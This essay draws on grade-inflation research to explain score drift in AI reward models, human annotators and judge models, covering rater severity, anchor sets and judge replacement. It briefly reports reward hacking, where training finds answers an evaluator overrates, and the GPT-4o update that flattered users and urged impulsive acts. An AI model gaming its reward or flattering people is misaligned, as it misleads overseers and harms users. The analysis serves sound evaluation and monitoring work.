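# What grade inflation research suggests about score drift in AI evaluators

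## What grades, ratings and reward scores measure

Grade inflation is a rise in grades without a matching rise in the quality of the work. Education researchers have studied it for decades, along with remedies that schools and universities try, such as caps on top grades, grading on a curve and quotas. The same problem can arise in any scoring done over a long period. Score drift is a broader term for any change over time, up or down, in the score that the same work would receive.

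AI developers use scores like these to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. They also use them to compare models, decide whether a model is fit for release and monitor it once it is in use. People supply some of the scores, and other models supply many of the rest. A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to produce the score that another model is trained to raise. A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. When an evaluator drifts, a developer can mistake a change in the scoring for a change in the product. Whether a cap or a curve would help depends on what moved the scores and what the developer wants them for.

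### The jobs of a grade

*Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by the college's dean of undergraduate education, names three functions of grading, which are to motivate students to engage with their courses, show them whether they have mastered the material, and distinguish the strongest work for honors, prizes and graduate admissions. Grades also certify whether a student has earned credit. At Harvard, a D earns credit toward the degree and an E does not, however the rest of the class did.

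Scores in AI have much the same uses as grades. The incentive corresponds to the training signal, the number that training pushes a model to increase. Ranking corresponds to model selection, where a developer keeps the best of several models or answers. Certification corresponds to a release decision, where a model must reach a set score on a test before the public can use it. Feedback corresponds to monitoring, where a company uses scores on live conversations to see whether its product is getting better or worse.

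The analogy between students and models is weakest on incentives. A student who has secured an A can stop there, and Claybaugh reports that Harvard students do, turning to extra courses or activities outside class. Training, however, keeps adjusting a model's parameters in whatever direction raises the score.

One number may not serve all these purposes. LearningWell's *The Grading Game* discusses the work of Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, education scholars who doubt that any single grading system can do so and call present methods "too clumsy for the work we want them to do." A grade that sharply separates the top students may discourage the others. A score may be good enough to pick the better of two answers but useless for deciding whether either is safe.

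### Where scores enter in training and monitoring

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train a language model on human judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey it from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further, without scores, on good answers that people have written. Annotators then compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best, which is the only step where a person judges quality. In one example from the survey, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The annotator prefers an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source to one that is just "Jacob Zuma".

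The developer then fits a reward model to a large collection of such choices. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty term keeps the language model close to its starting point, because training would otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model.

Developers vary this recipe. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of a human annotator. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so neither a person nor a reward model has to score it. In best-of-N sampling, the developer skips the training step. The model writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest reward.

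In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) gave twelve judge models 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Each judge received an essay with the official rubric and returned five scores, one per competency, from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total between 0 and 1000. People wrote the rubric, but no person took part in the scoring.

Companies also use AI judges to monitor their products. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes how a judge scores each interaction, a dashboard tracks the rolling average, and a drop in that average alerts the staff on call. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines research pipelines in which a judge model scores research proposals in place of a human reviewer, and the scores can decide which proposals go forward.

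### Ratings, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Sunkavalli's judges gave absolute ratings, scoring each essay on its own, while the annotators in the survey made pairwise comparisons. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on machine translation, notes that developers can train a reward model on either. Comparisons are more common, since people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

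To turn comparisons into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the annotator should choose A about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

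Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to another answer's reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value for this reason.

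An annotator who grows equally more generous toward all answers will still make the same choices between them. Even if that generosity did enter the rewards, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which model scores highest in training. A change of taste, such as a growing preference for longer answers, does affect comparisons. Comparisons can also lose information. Liu and colleagues describe versions of the formula with a reliability factor β, in which the probability of choosing A over B is σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the annotator picks A 73% of the time when β is 1, but only about 52% of the time, close to chance, when β is 0.1.

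### Standards and rankings

Schools make a related distinction between criterion-referenced scoring, which compares work with a stated standard, and norm-referenced scoring, which compares candidates with each other. Grading on a curve is the familiar example of norm-referenced scoring. *A Practical Guide to Grade Adjustment or Curving* explains that a curve limits the number of grades in each category regardless of how well the students performed in absolute terms. A curve is one form of fixed-distribution scoring, meaning any rule that sets in advance what share of items may or must get each score. A cap is a milder form that limits only the top score.

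Many real scales combine absolute and relative measures. In Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies*, a faculty subcommittee describes mastery as an absolute measure and distinction as a relative one. It points out that the college's letter grades include both, since every grade below an A indicates a level of mastery and the A adds "extraordinary distinction." All the students in a course could reach mastery, but not all of them could be distinguished. The subcommittee argues that if the work really has improved over the years, the bar for distinction should rise too.

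For honors, the subcommittee would replace the grade average with percentile rank, (r − 1) / (n − 1) for the student ranked r from the bottom in a class of n. The average percentile rank is one half in every class, so it cannot inflate, but it also cannot rise when this year's class has learned more than last year's. Any purely norm-referenced score has this limitation.

A pairwise comparison is norm-referenced scoring, because it judges an answer against one other answer. Reward models learn from such relative judgements but give each answer its own score, which looks like a grade against a standard.

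### Severity, drift and compression

Severity is how low a rater scores on average, compared with a reference, on the same work, and leniency is the opposite. Raters who otherwise seem equally good can differ greatly in severity. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest and most generous judges were 219 points apart on the 1000-point scale, although each judge's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56. Correlation does not measure severity, because taking 100 points off every essay would leave a judge's correlation with the human scores unchanged. A developer who validates a judge by correlation alone has therefore not checked its severity. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so they are a weak basis for saying which judge is too harsh, but the distance between the judges does not depend on them.

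Measurement researchers call a change in a rater's severity over time "severity drift". Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, notes that it appears even within hours or days when one person marks many candidates. Severity drift is the simplest kind of score drift, but a rater can also change what they reward while staying equally strict on average.

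Compression is the bunching of scores in a narrow part of the scale, so that unequal work gets equal marks. It can accompany inflation, as at Harvard, where As made up 60.2% of grades in 2025, but a harsh rater who gives nearly everyone a 3 out of 10 also compresses scores. The grades alone are enough to show compression, while establishing inflation also requires knowing something about the work. Claybaugh considers the work when she doubts that three-fifths of it meets the handbook's definition of an A, "exceptional quality."

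### Three ways a scale can change

Suppose a judge scores three answers 4, 6 and 8, and later scores the same answers again. Zhang and Yang, who studied the effects of replacing one version of a judge with another, distinguish three kinds of change.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Origin shift | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Order shift | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
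| Resolution shift | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Zhang and Yang write the score of an item x as g(w·z(x) + b), where z(x) is the judge's assessments on separate criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight of each criterion, b is a constant offset, and g is the rising curve that converts the result into a mark. A change in b causes an origin shift, in which all scores move together. A change in the balance of the weights w causes an order shift, in which items change places in the ranking. A flattening of g causes a resolution shift, in which different items stop getting different scores.

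The averages in the table are a poor guide to how much damage each shift does. The order shift leaves the average at 6, so a dashboard that tracked only the mean would miss it. The resolution shift looks like more generous scoring, but the judge no longer distinguishes between the answers.

How much each change matters depends on what the scores are used for. If answers need a 7 to pass, only C passes under the old scores, but B also passes after the origin shift, even though B is the same answer. That shift does not affect which answer ranks first, and subtracting 1 from each score reverses it. After the order shift, C still ranks first and is still the only answer to pass, but a training process would now favor A over B. A conversion that keeps the scores in the same order cannot fix this. After the resolution shift, all the answers pass and tie for first, and no conversion can recover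 the lost differences between them.

### Why a higher average is ambiguous

All of this assumed that the same work is scored twice. In practice, the students change each year and the answers change with each version of a model. The average score may then rise because the work is better, because the grader is more lenient, or because the work contains more of what the grader rewards without any more of the quality the scores are meant to measure.

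Uto's model of human scoring makes the first half of the problem exact. In its basic form, the odds that rater r at time t gives candidate j a score of k, and not k − 1, follow

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = D(θ_j − β_rt − d_k)

where θ is the candidate's ability, β the rater's severity at that time, d the difficulty of the step up to k, and D a fixed constant. Ability and severity enter only through their difference. A year in which every candidate improves by half a unit yields the same scores as a year in which every rater softens by half a unit. Only a link between the years, some work or some rater known to have stayed the same, can separate the two.

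In *Graduate grade inflation at a U.S. research-intensive university* (2026), Lee, Kuncel and Sackett describe rising grades as a necessary but insufficient sign of inflation. Comparing grades with an outside measure can help. The National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB), which oversees the US national school tests, reported in *High School Graduates Earning More Credits and Better Grades Than in Past* (2022) that the class of 2019 had the highest grade average on record, while national grade 12 scores in mathematics and science had held steady or fallen over the decade. This suggests softer grading but doesn't prove it, since those students also took more demanding courses, and a grade covers work that a national test leaves out.

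In *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) say the ideal test for grade inflation would compare the grades of students from different years who did equally well on an assessment of constant difficulty covering everything they learn in college. They approximated this at a public liberal arts college where two required science courses reused their final exams. In each course, 9 of the 12 finals given to students who entered from 2001 to 2012 were identical to one from another year, and machines or teams of graders marked them. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by about 0.06 points with each later year of entry. The final counted for only 20 to 26% of the grade, so better work during the term could explain part of the rise. Softer grading is still the more natural explanation, because the trend continued for a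 decade.

Li's remedy for AI monitoring follows the same logic. When the average score on the dashboard falls, either the product has become worse or someone has updated the judge. To tell which, Li sets aside an anchor set, a fixed group of items with trusted human scores, and has the current judge re-score it at regular intervals. Changes to the product don't affect these items, so any change in their scores comes from the judge.

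Neither the repeated exam nor the anchor set can detect work that has adapted to the grader's preferences. Liu and colleagues call the AI version reward hacking, in which training finds answers that the reward model overrates. These answers are often repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style, and people rate them poorly. Because the judge has not changed, its scores for the anchor set stay the same while the average score for new answers rises, which looks like real progress. Students can learn a teacher's preferences too, but a training algorithm searches for them systematically and over far more attempts. Distinguishing reward hacking from real progress requires a measure that played no part in the training, such as fresh human judgements of the new answers.

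## Why human raters become more lenient

Raters may give the same work higher scores because someone with a stake in the result pressures them to. Their judgement can also shift with practice, even without pressure. The difference matters for AI because many of the people who score a model's answers never meet anyone who would suffer from a low score.

### Pressure on instructors at Harvard

In the summer of 2025, Claybaugh's office asked Harvard faculty who direct degree programs or teach large introductory courses about their grading. About half said they could not award the grades that students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. One felt able to do it only after getting tenure. Because of their roles, their answers are informed but may not be typical.

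In Claybaugh's account, faculty face a collective-action problem, in which each acts reasonably but together they produce a result that nearly all of them dislike. Colleagues and students judge a course's grading against other courses, so an instructor who alone returned to an older standard would look harsh. Instructors also compete for students, because high enrollment guarantees teaching work for graduate students and helps a department argue for new faculty posts. An instructor can raise enrollment by lowering standards, and once some do, the others risk losing students unless they follow.

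Course evaluations add to the pressure to grade leniently. Until 2008, a student committee handed out the forms, and faculty could opt out. The faculty then voted to make evaluations compulsory, and the institutional research office took over. Instructors outside the tenure system now fear that low evaluation scores will hurt their job prospects, and tenure-track faculty fear for their chances of tenure.

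These fears may be exaggerated. Claybaugh cites a March 2025 analysis by Nina Zipser and Lisa Mincielli, in which grades only weakly predicted evaluation scores and workload didn't predict them at all. Faculty nonetheless believe that both determine their scores, and that belief is enough to make them grade leniently. But the analysis may understate the risk of grading more strictly than one's colleagues. When three-fifths of all grades are As, most courses have similar grades, so comparing them can't show what would happen to an instructor who started giving Bs. At Wellesley College, students' ratings of instructors did fall after the college capped grades.

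The timing suggests that evaluations are only part of the explanation. They became compulsory in 2008, but grades climbed slowly in the early 2010s, faster in the late 2010s, and then jumped in the year of remote teaching. Another cause Claybaugh gives fits those dates better. For about a decade, the College has urged faculty to remember that some students arrive less prepared than others, some have difficult family situations, and nearly all are under stress. Many instructors, unsure how best to help, became more lenient.

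Some of the rise also came from a change in what grades reward. Many instructors replaced high-stakes exams with frequent small assignments, hoping that students would remember more, and some found that these assignments rewarded effort better than they measured performance. Others give an A to anyone who completes all the assigned work. An instructor who does this has adopted a different standard rather than become more generous in applying the old one. Claybaugh's evidence is mainly what people told her office, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

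### Why one school might inflate without rivals

Schools can inflate grades without competing with each other. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) describes a school that inflates its grades even though it has no rivals and employers know it is inflating them.

The school has good students and mediocre ones. In a favorable year a share φF of its students are good, and in an unfavorable year a smaller share φU. The school knows which students are good and what kind of year it is. Employers know neither, but they see how many As the school gave, and they pay each graduate what someone with that grade from that school is worth on average. The school wants high wages for all its graduates, but it gives the wages of good students R times as much weight as those of mediocre students, with R greater than 1.

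In a favorable year the school grades honestly. In an unfavorable year it can also grade honestly, or it can give as many As as in a favorable year, so that some mediocre students get them too. If employers took every large batch of As at face value, the school would often gain by inflating. If it always inflated, employers would discount its As. The two forces balance when the school inflates in unfavorable years with probability

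p* = (π / (1 − π)) × (φF / φU) × 1 / (R − 1)

where π is the chance of a favorable year. If the formula gives more than 1, the school always inflates.

Suppose a school has 100 students, of whom 60 are good in a favorable year and 30 in an unfavorable one. One year in three is favorable, R is 3, and a good graduate is worth 100 to an employer and a mediocre one 50. Then p* is ½ × 2 × ½, or one half, so the school inflates grades in half of unfavorable years. When an employer sees 60 As, the year is equally likely to be favorable, with every A student worth 100, or inflated, with A students worth 75 on average. The employer therefore pays each A student 87.5. In an unfavorable year, inflating raises the pay of 30 mediocre students by 37.5 each, a gain of 1,125. It lowers the pay of the 30 good students by 12.5 each, a total of 375, which the school counts three times, for a loss of 1,125.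 The gain equals the loss, so the school is indifferent between inflating and grading accurately, and can inflate in some unfavorable years and not in others.

Employers pay the right amount on average, so they lose nothing in this version of the model. Mediocre students gain and good students lose. The school is worse off than it would be if everyone could see its students' ability, because in a favorable year its good students earn 87.5 when they are worth 100. It would gain from a binding promise to grade honestly, but it cannot make one. Chan and colleagues compare this to a well-known result about monetary policy, in which a government does better when a rule limits its discretion. The result supports an outside rule on grades, though a crude cap could also do harm. In the example, a cap of 30 As would prevent inflation in unfavorable years, but half of the good students would get a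 B in favorable ones.

In Chan and colleagues' model, a school with a better reputation inflates grades more often because people find its grades easier to believe. Schools inflate less when employers can detect it. Chan and colleagues suggest that this is why grades tend to be higher in the humanities and social sciences than in physics, where exams expose weak students more easily. When they extend the model to two schools whose student quality is related, easy grades at one make easy grades at the other more believable, so inflation can spread even if the schools don't compete for students.

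The theory explains why grades are too high, but not why they keep rising. To explain the rise, Chan and colleagues have to assume that schools have come to care more about placing all their students, relative to the downside of exaggerating. They point to consumer attitudes among parents and the growing role of course evaluations. Some economists doubt that inflation does as much harm as the model implies. An article at VoxEU argues that the freedom to grade strategically gives schools a reason to invest in better teaching, which can leave employers better off than fully informative grades would.

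### Rising ratings in online marketplaces

Schools rarely have a confidential second grade to compare with the official one, but one large online labor market did for a while. Filippas, Horton and Golden (*Reputation Inflation*, 2020) studied this market, where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and graphic design and rate them from 1 to 5 stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data, including one for home rentals.

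Better freelancers could explain some of the increase. To find out how much, Filippas and colleagues looked for measures of satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate. The site had begun to ask employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show their answers to freelancers or other employers. Over about nine months, the private scores fell while the public scores for the same contracts rose slightly. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public, while almost no employers gave a good private answer and a low public score.

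For their other measure, the researchers trained a program to predict an employer's star rating from the written comment, using only comments from an early period, and then ran it on later ones. The predicted ratings rose over time, but much less than the actual ratings. By this estimate, more than half of the increase in ratings over six years was inflation, and the true share is higher if the comments grew kinder too. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

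Employers' reluctance to hurt freelancers would make ratings high, but it doesn't by itself explain why they kept rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that a given rating does more harm when other freelancers' ratings are higher. Three stars does little damage when many freelancers have three, but it can lose someone the next job when almost all have five. A considerate employer then gives a four instead of a three, which makes four the new bad rating, and the process repeats.

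A policy change at the site let them test this. After ten months, the site began showing future employers each freelancer's average private score, in batches that usually hid who had given which score. The private scores started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers had little reason to fear revenge, since freelancers usually couldn't identify them, but they had a new reason to worry about the freelancer's prospects. Anonymity therefore did not stop these ratings from rising once they had consequences for the person rated, which is a problem for any system that needs honest scores to have consequences.

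### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users can give a chatbot's answer is the closest thing in AI to a marketplace rating. In April 2025 OpenAI used this feedback as an extra reward in training GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the new version within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

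*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

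The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because the users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

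In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, from May 2, blames both the combination of changes and the decision to overrule the testers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It gives no result from training the same model without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

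The episode resembles grade inflation less than it first appears to. The model's answers changed, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users had become more lenient, in the sense that they would have approved of an old answer more in April than in March. The users were more like students filling in course evaluations, and the model was like an instructor who depends on them. Instructors at Harvard soften their grades because they believe that students will reward them for it, whether or not this is true, while a training algorithm responds only to the rewards that answers actually receive. If users approve of agreeable answers more often, training on their approval makes such answers more common.

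OpenAI could not have solved this problem by fixing the distribution, for example by counting only the best-liked fifth of answers as good. If users prefer agreeable answers, those would still have filled that fifth.

### Which raters face this pressure

In their marketplace study, Filippas and colleagues expect more inflation where a bad rating hurts a particular person and the rater also suffers for it, through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. By this rough test, Harvard instructors and employers of freelancers are prone to inflation. People who review a blender or a restaurant are less so, and ratings on Amazon and Yelp are more spread out. Someone who marks anonymous exam scripts, or compares two chatbot answers for a data company, has almost no connection of this kind to whoever produced the work. A chatbot user doesn't have a freelancer's career to worry about either, but may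 still like flattery.

Chan and colleagues point to raters with commercial ties, such as auditors, stock analysts and magazines that review their own advertisers' products. These raters know more than the public does and benefit from favorable verdicts. A company that tests its own AI model before release is in a similar position. If that comparison holds, the people who decide whether a model is ready face more pressure to be lenient than the annotators whose judgements train it, though none of these studies looked at AI companies.

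### How practice can raise scores

In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, Kieran O'Connor and Amar Cheema of the University of Virginia found that people give higher scores the longer they have been evaluating. Pressure from the person being rated was an unlikely explanation in the cases they studied.

O'Connor and Cheema's best-known data come from the television contest *Dancing With the Stars*. They collected 5,511 scores over 20 seasons from the three judges who had been on the show since it began, and the average rose season by season. Because the dancing may have improved, they controlled for the experience of the professional partners and looked separately at professionals who had appeared in both halves of the run. The University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time* also reports that guest judges' scores showed no upward trend.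 This is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because better dancing should have raised the guests' scores too.

University grades followed the same pattern. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes data on 991 course sections at a large US university between 2000 and 2009. When the same instructor taught a course repeatedly, grades rose from about a B+ to an A− over some 20 offerings. O'Connor and Cheema controlled for the calendar year to separate this from the general rise in grades, and found that neither better students nor better teaching explained it. But instructors face pressure from students and may learn over the years how to avoid complaints, so the course data can't isolate the effect of practice.

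O'Connor and Cheema asked 168 participants to rate ten short stories in random order, one a day, over two weeks. Because the order was random, later stories were no better on average than earlier ones, yet participants tended to rate each story more highly than the one before. They said rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, and did not believe their ratings had become more favorable.

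O'Connor argues that as judging takes less effort, raters attribute the comfortable feeling to the work and conclude that it must be good. In a further experiment, participants who found the process easier gave higher ratings, which supports this explanation. Shuffling the items spreads the bias evenly within a session but doesn't remove it, and everything the rater scores next month may still get a higher mark. O'Connor suggests telling raters about the pattern and giving them an explicit standard.

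Even if each instructor becomes more lenient with experience, grades across the whole group need not keep rising. If experienced instructors retire at a steady rate and newcomers start at the old standard, average experience stays the same and so does average leniency. Grades would keep rising only if newcomers started out as lenient as their predecessors had become, as they might if they looked at recent grades to see what was normal. Claybaugh reports that new faculty at Harvard are surprised by how leniently the college grades, so they do seem to arrive with a stricter standard. They could then give it up for fear of being outliers.

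### Drift among trained essay scorers

Professional exam scorers use detailed rubrics, supervisors check their work, and they usually know nothing about the candidate. If practice always made raters more lenient, their scores should still gradually rise, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Uto had ten raters mark 134 student essays over four days, about a quarter of them each day, in a random order for each rater. One rater became steadily more lenient over the first three days, by almost half a standard deviation of the students' ability. Two became harsher after the first day, one moved back and forth, and the other six hardly changed. Average severity across all ten barely changed, from −0.29 on the first day to −0.31 on the last. To check the method, Uto told a few additional raters to become harsher, milder or erratic, and the statistical model detected each pattern.

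The direction of drift still varies over longer periods. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes research by Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge on a test used in several US states. They compared scorers' marks from 2016 to 2018 with expert marks on benchmark answers. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while scoring of short answers in English became slightly harsher. Essay scoring became a little harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. In total, these shifts changed a student's result by less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

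*Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) found that essay raters in a statewide examination drifted toward the mean. This kind of drift reduces the differences between raters but does not necessarily change the average. Individual raters can be hard to predict even when a program is stable overall. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) examined records of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014 and found that a rater's severity and consistency in one year poorly predicted those in the next.

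Scores can even fall after examiners have had practice. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports on clinical exams in which examiners watch medical students at work. The same video performances appeared early in some sequences and late in others, and examiners scored them slightly lower, by 6.2%, when they came late.

These findings don't refute O'Connor and Cheema, whose raters mostly worked for weeks or years and relied more on personal taste. Fatigue within a single day could easily push scores the other way. But the findings do show that a developer shouldn't subtract a standard amount from human scores each year on the assumption that they inflate. When raters have a clear rubric and someone checks their work, the group's scores usually drift little, though an individual's can drift a lot.

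### Paid annotators

AI companies seldom have a workforce like that of large testing organizations. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) explain that those organizations have many highly trained scorers, who often make a career of the work, while AI developers hire people through crowdsourcing sites or through data companies that bring in experts for temporary projects. The developers' pools may be small and poorly trained, so a few unusual raters can affect the result.

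Short contracts leave less time for the gradual increase in leniency that O'Connor and Cheema found, but turnover also causes drift. If the harshest third of a pool leaves and average raters replace them, scores rise even though no individual rater has become more lenient.

New guidelines can move scores just as abruptly. Under the rubric for an early OpenAI project, raters of news summaries could give no more than 5 out of 7 for accuracy if a summary mentioned anything that was not in the article, however minor. If a developer relaxed such a rule to allow harmless background facts, many unchanged summaries could go from 5 to 7. The change might be sensible, but scores from before and after it would not be comparable.

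Annotators' criteria can also shift while the instructions stay the same. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, such as a fraudulent payment or a diseased cell. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined this problem in earlier experiments and on a medical crowdsourcing platform, and warn that the missed cases can pass into AI systems through the training labels. Something similar could happen to people who check chatbot answers. As models improve, serious errors become rarer, and annotators may overlook a larger share of those that remain. Scores would then rise faster than quality, even if annotators were under no pressure to be lenient and had no wish to be. Epping and colleagues studied detection rather than quality ratings, so this is a risk to test for, not an established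 cause of drift.

### Correcting scores for severity

Testing companies have statistical methods for removing differences in severity between raters, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried one on the ratings from OpenAI's summary project. Fifteen raters had given 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers and a program that copied an article's first three sentences. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality.

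The method uses a relative of Uto's formula, with summaries in place of candidates:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

Here θ is the quality of summary n, ρ is the severity of rater j, and δ is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension i. The term τ describes how the rater uses the scale, for instance by avoiding very high and very low scores. If several raters score overlapping sets of summaries, the method can estimate all of these together and produce a quality score adjusted for differences between raters.

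Three raters were consistently lenient, three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, T5, a model trained on examples without human feedback, scored higher than the other models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. The higher-ranked of these two had happened to get severe raters, including the one who kept to the middle of the scale.

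If the correction is right, a developer who relied on the raw averages would have picked the wrong model. But the corrected ranking is not certain, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted their statistical model separately for each source of summaries, after an attempt to include all the sources in one model failed. Adding the same amount to every θ and every ρ leaves the formula unchanged, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the separate results share a common zero. They call the work a proof of concept, and it compares raters within a single project but doesn't follow them over time.

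To correct for drift over time, developers would need the same overlap between periods, which an anchor set can provide.

### What pairwise comparison removes

Pairwise comparisons need no correction for a uniform change in severity, because the same ρ applies to both answers and cancels:

(θ_A − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B

OpenAI's summary project trained its reward model on comparisons between pairs of summaries and used 7-point ratings to evaluate the finished models. A rater who was equally harsh or lenient toward every summary could therefore distort the evaluation without affecting the reward.

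The cancellation fails when the annotator's criteria change. Suppose an annotator scores two answers on accuracy and warmth. Answer A is more accurate, and answer B is warmer. Accuracy counts for 80% of the judgement at first, but only 60% later.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Accuracy counts 80% | The same, but one point stricter | Accuracy counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
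| Answer B | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Chance of choosing A | | | 55% | 55% | 35% |

The last row uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Extra strictness changes both scores but not the choice. The new weights turn a slight preference for A into a clear preference for B, and a reward model trained on the later choices would favor warmth over accuracy. Severity also affects the comparison if an annotator is harsher on one kind of answer than another, for example after growing impatient with long answers. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that rater models typically assume a rater is equally severe with everyone and that severity doesn't depend on the order of rating, although bias toward particular subjects may make the first assumption unrealistic.

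In trials like those before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and at which of two answers users prefer when they see them side by side. Comparing answers removes the effect of some users being more generous than others, but the more flattering answer will still win if both generous and grudging users prefer it.

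## How scores move when a judge model is replaced

Human raters' standards shift gradually with experience, fatigue and pressure, and different raters shift in different directions. Scoring an essay does not change a judge model's parameters, so the model applies the same standard to the thousandth essay as to the first. Its standard shifts when someone changes the model, its instructions or the system that runs it, and this can suddenly affect everything it scores.

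### Three causes of a sudden change

Developers replace a judge when a newer model is better or cheaper, or when the provider withdraws the old one. The new model has different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and nothing ensures that it applies the same standard as the old one. Li tested this by having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and then Gemini 3.5 Flash score about 1,500 chatbot answers and 1,500 summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on eight of the nine criteria.

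A new prompt can have a larger effect. Li also kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores for the same summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23. Prompt changes that don't mention strictness can also affect severity. When Sunkavalli asked judges for one overall mark per essay instead of five marks for separate competencies, the severity of some judges changed by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores.

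The provider can also change a judge without telling anyone. Most developers rent their judges over the internet, and providers alter the models they serve for reasons such as safety updates, cost and new infrastructure, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each an address at which a provider serves one model, to find out how often this happens (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible start to its reply.

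They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or a little under one per endpoint per year. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a change, but it can't identify what changed or show whether a judge's scores would have moved.

### Noise from one run to the next

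Before blaming a replacement, a developer needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. A language model produces text by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of options. If z_i is the model's raw value for option i, the chance of drawing it is

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

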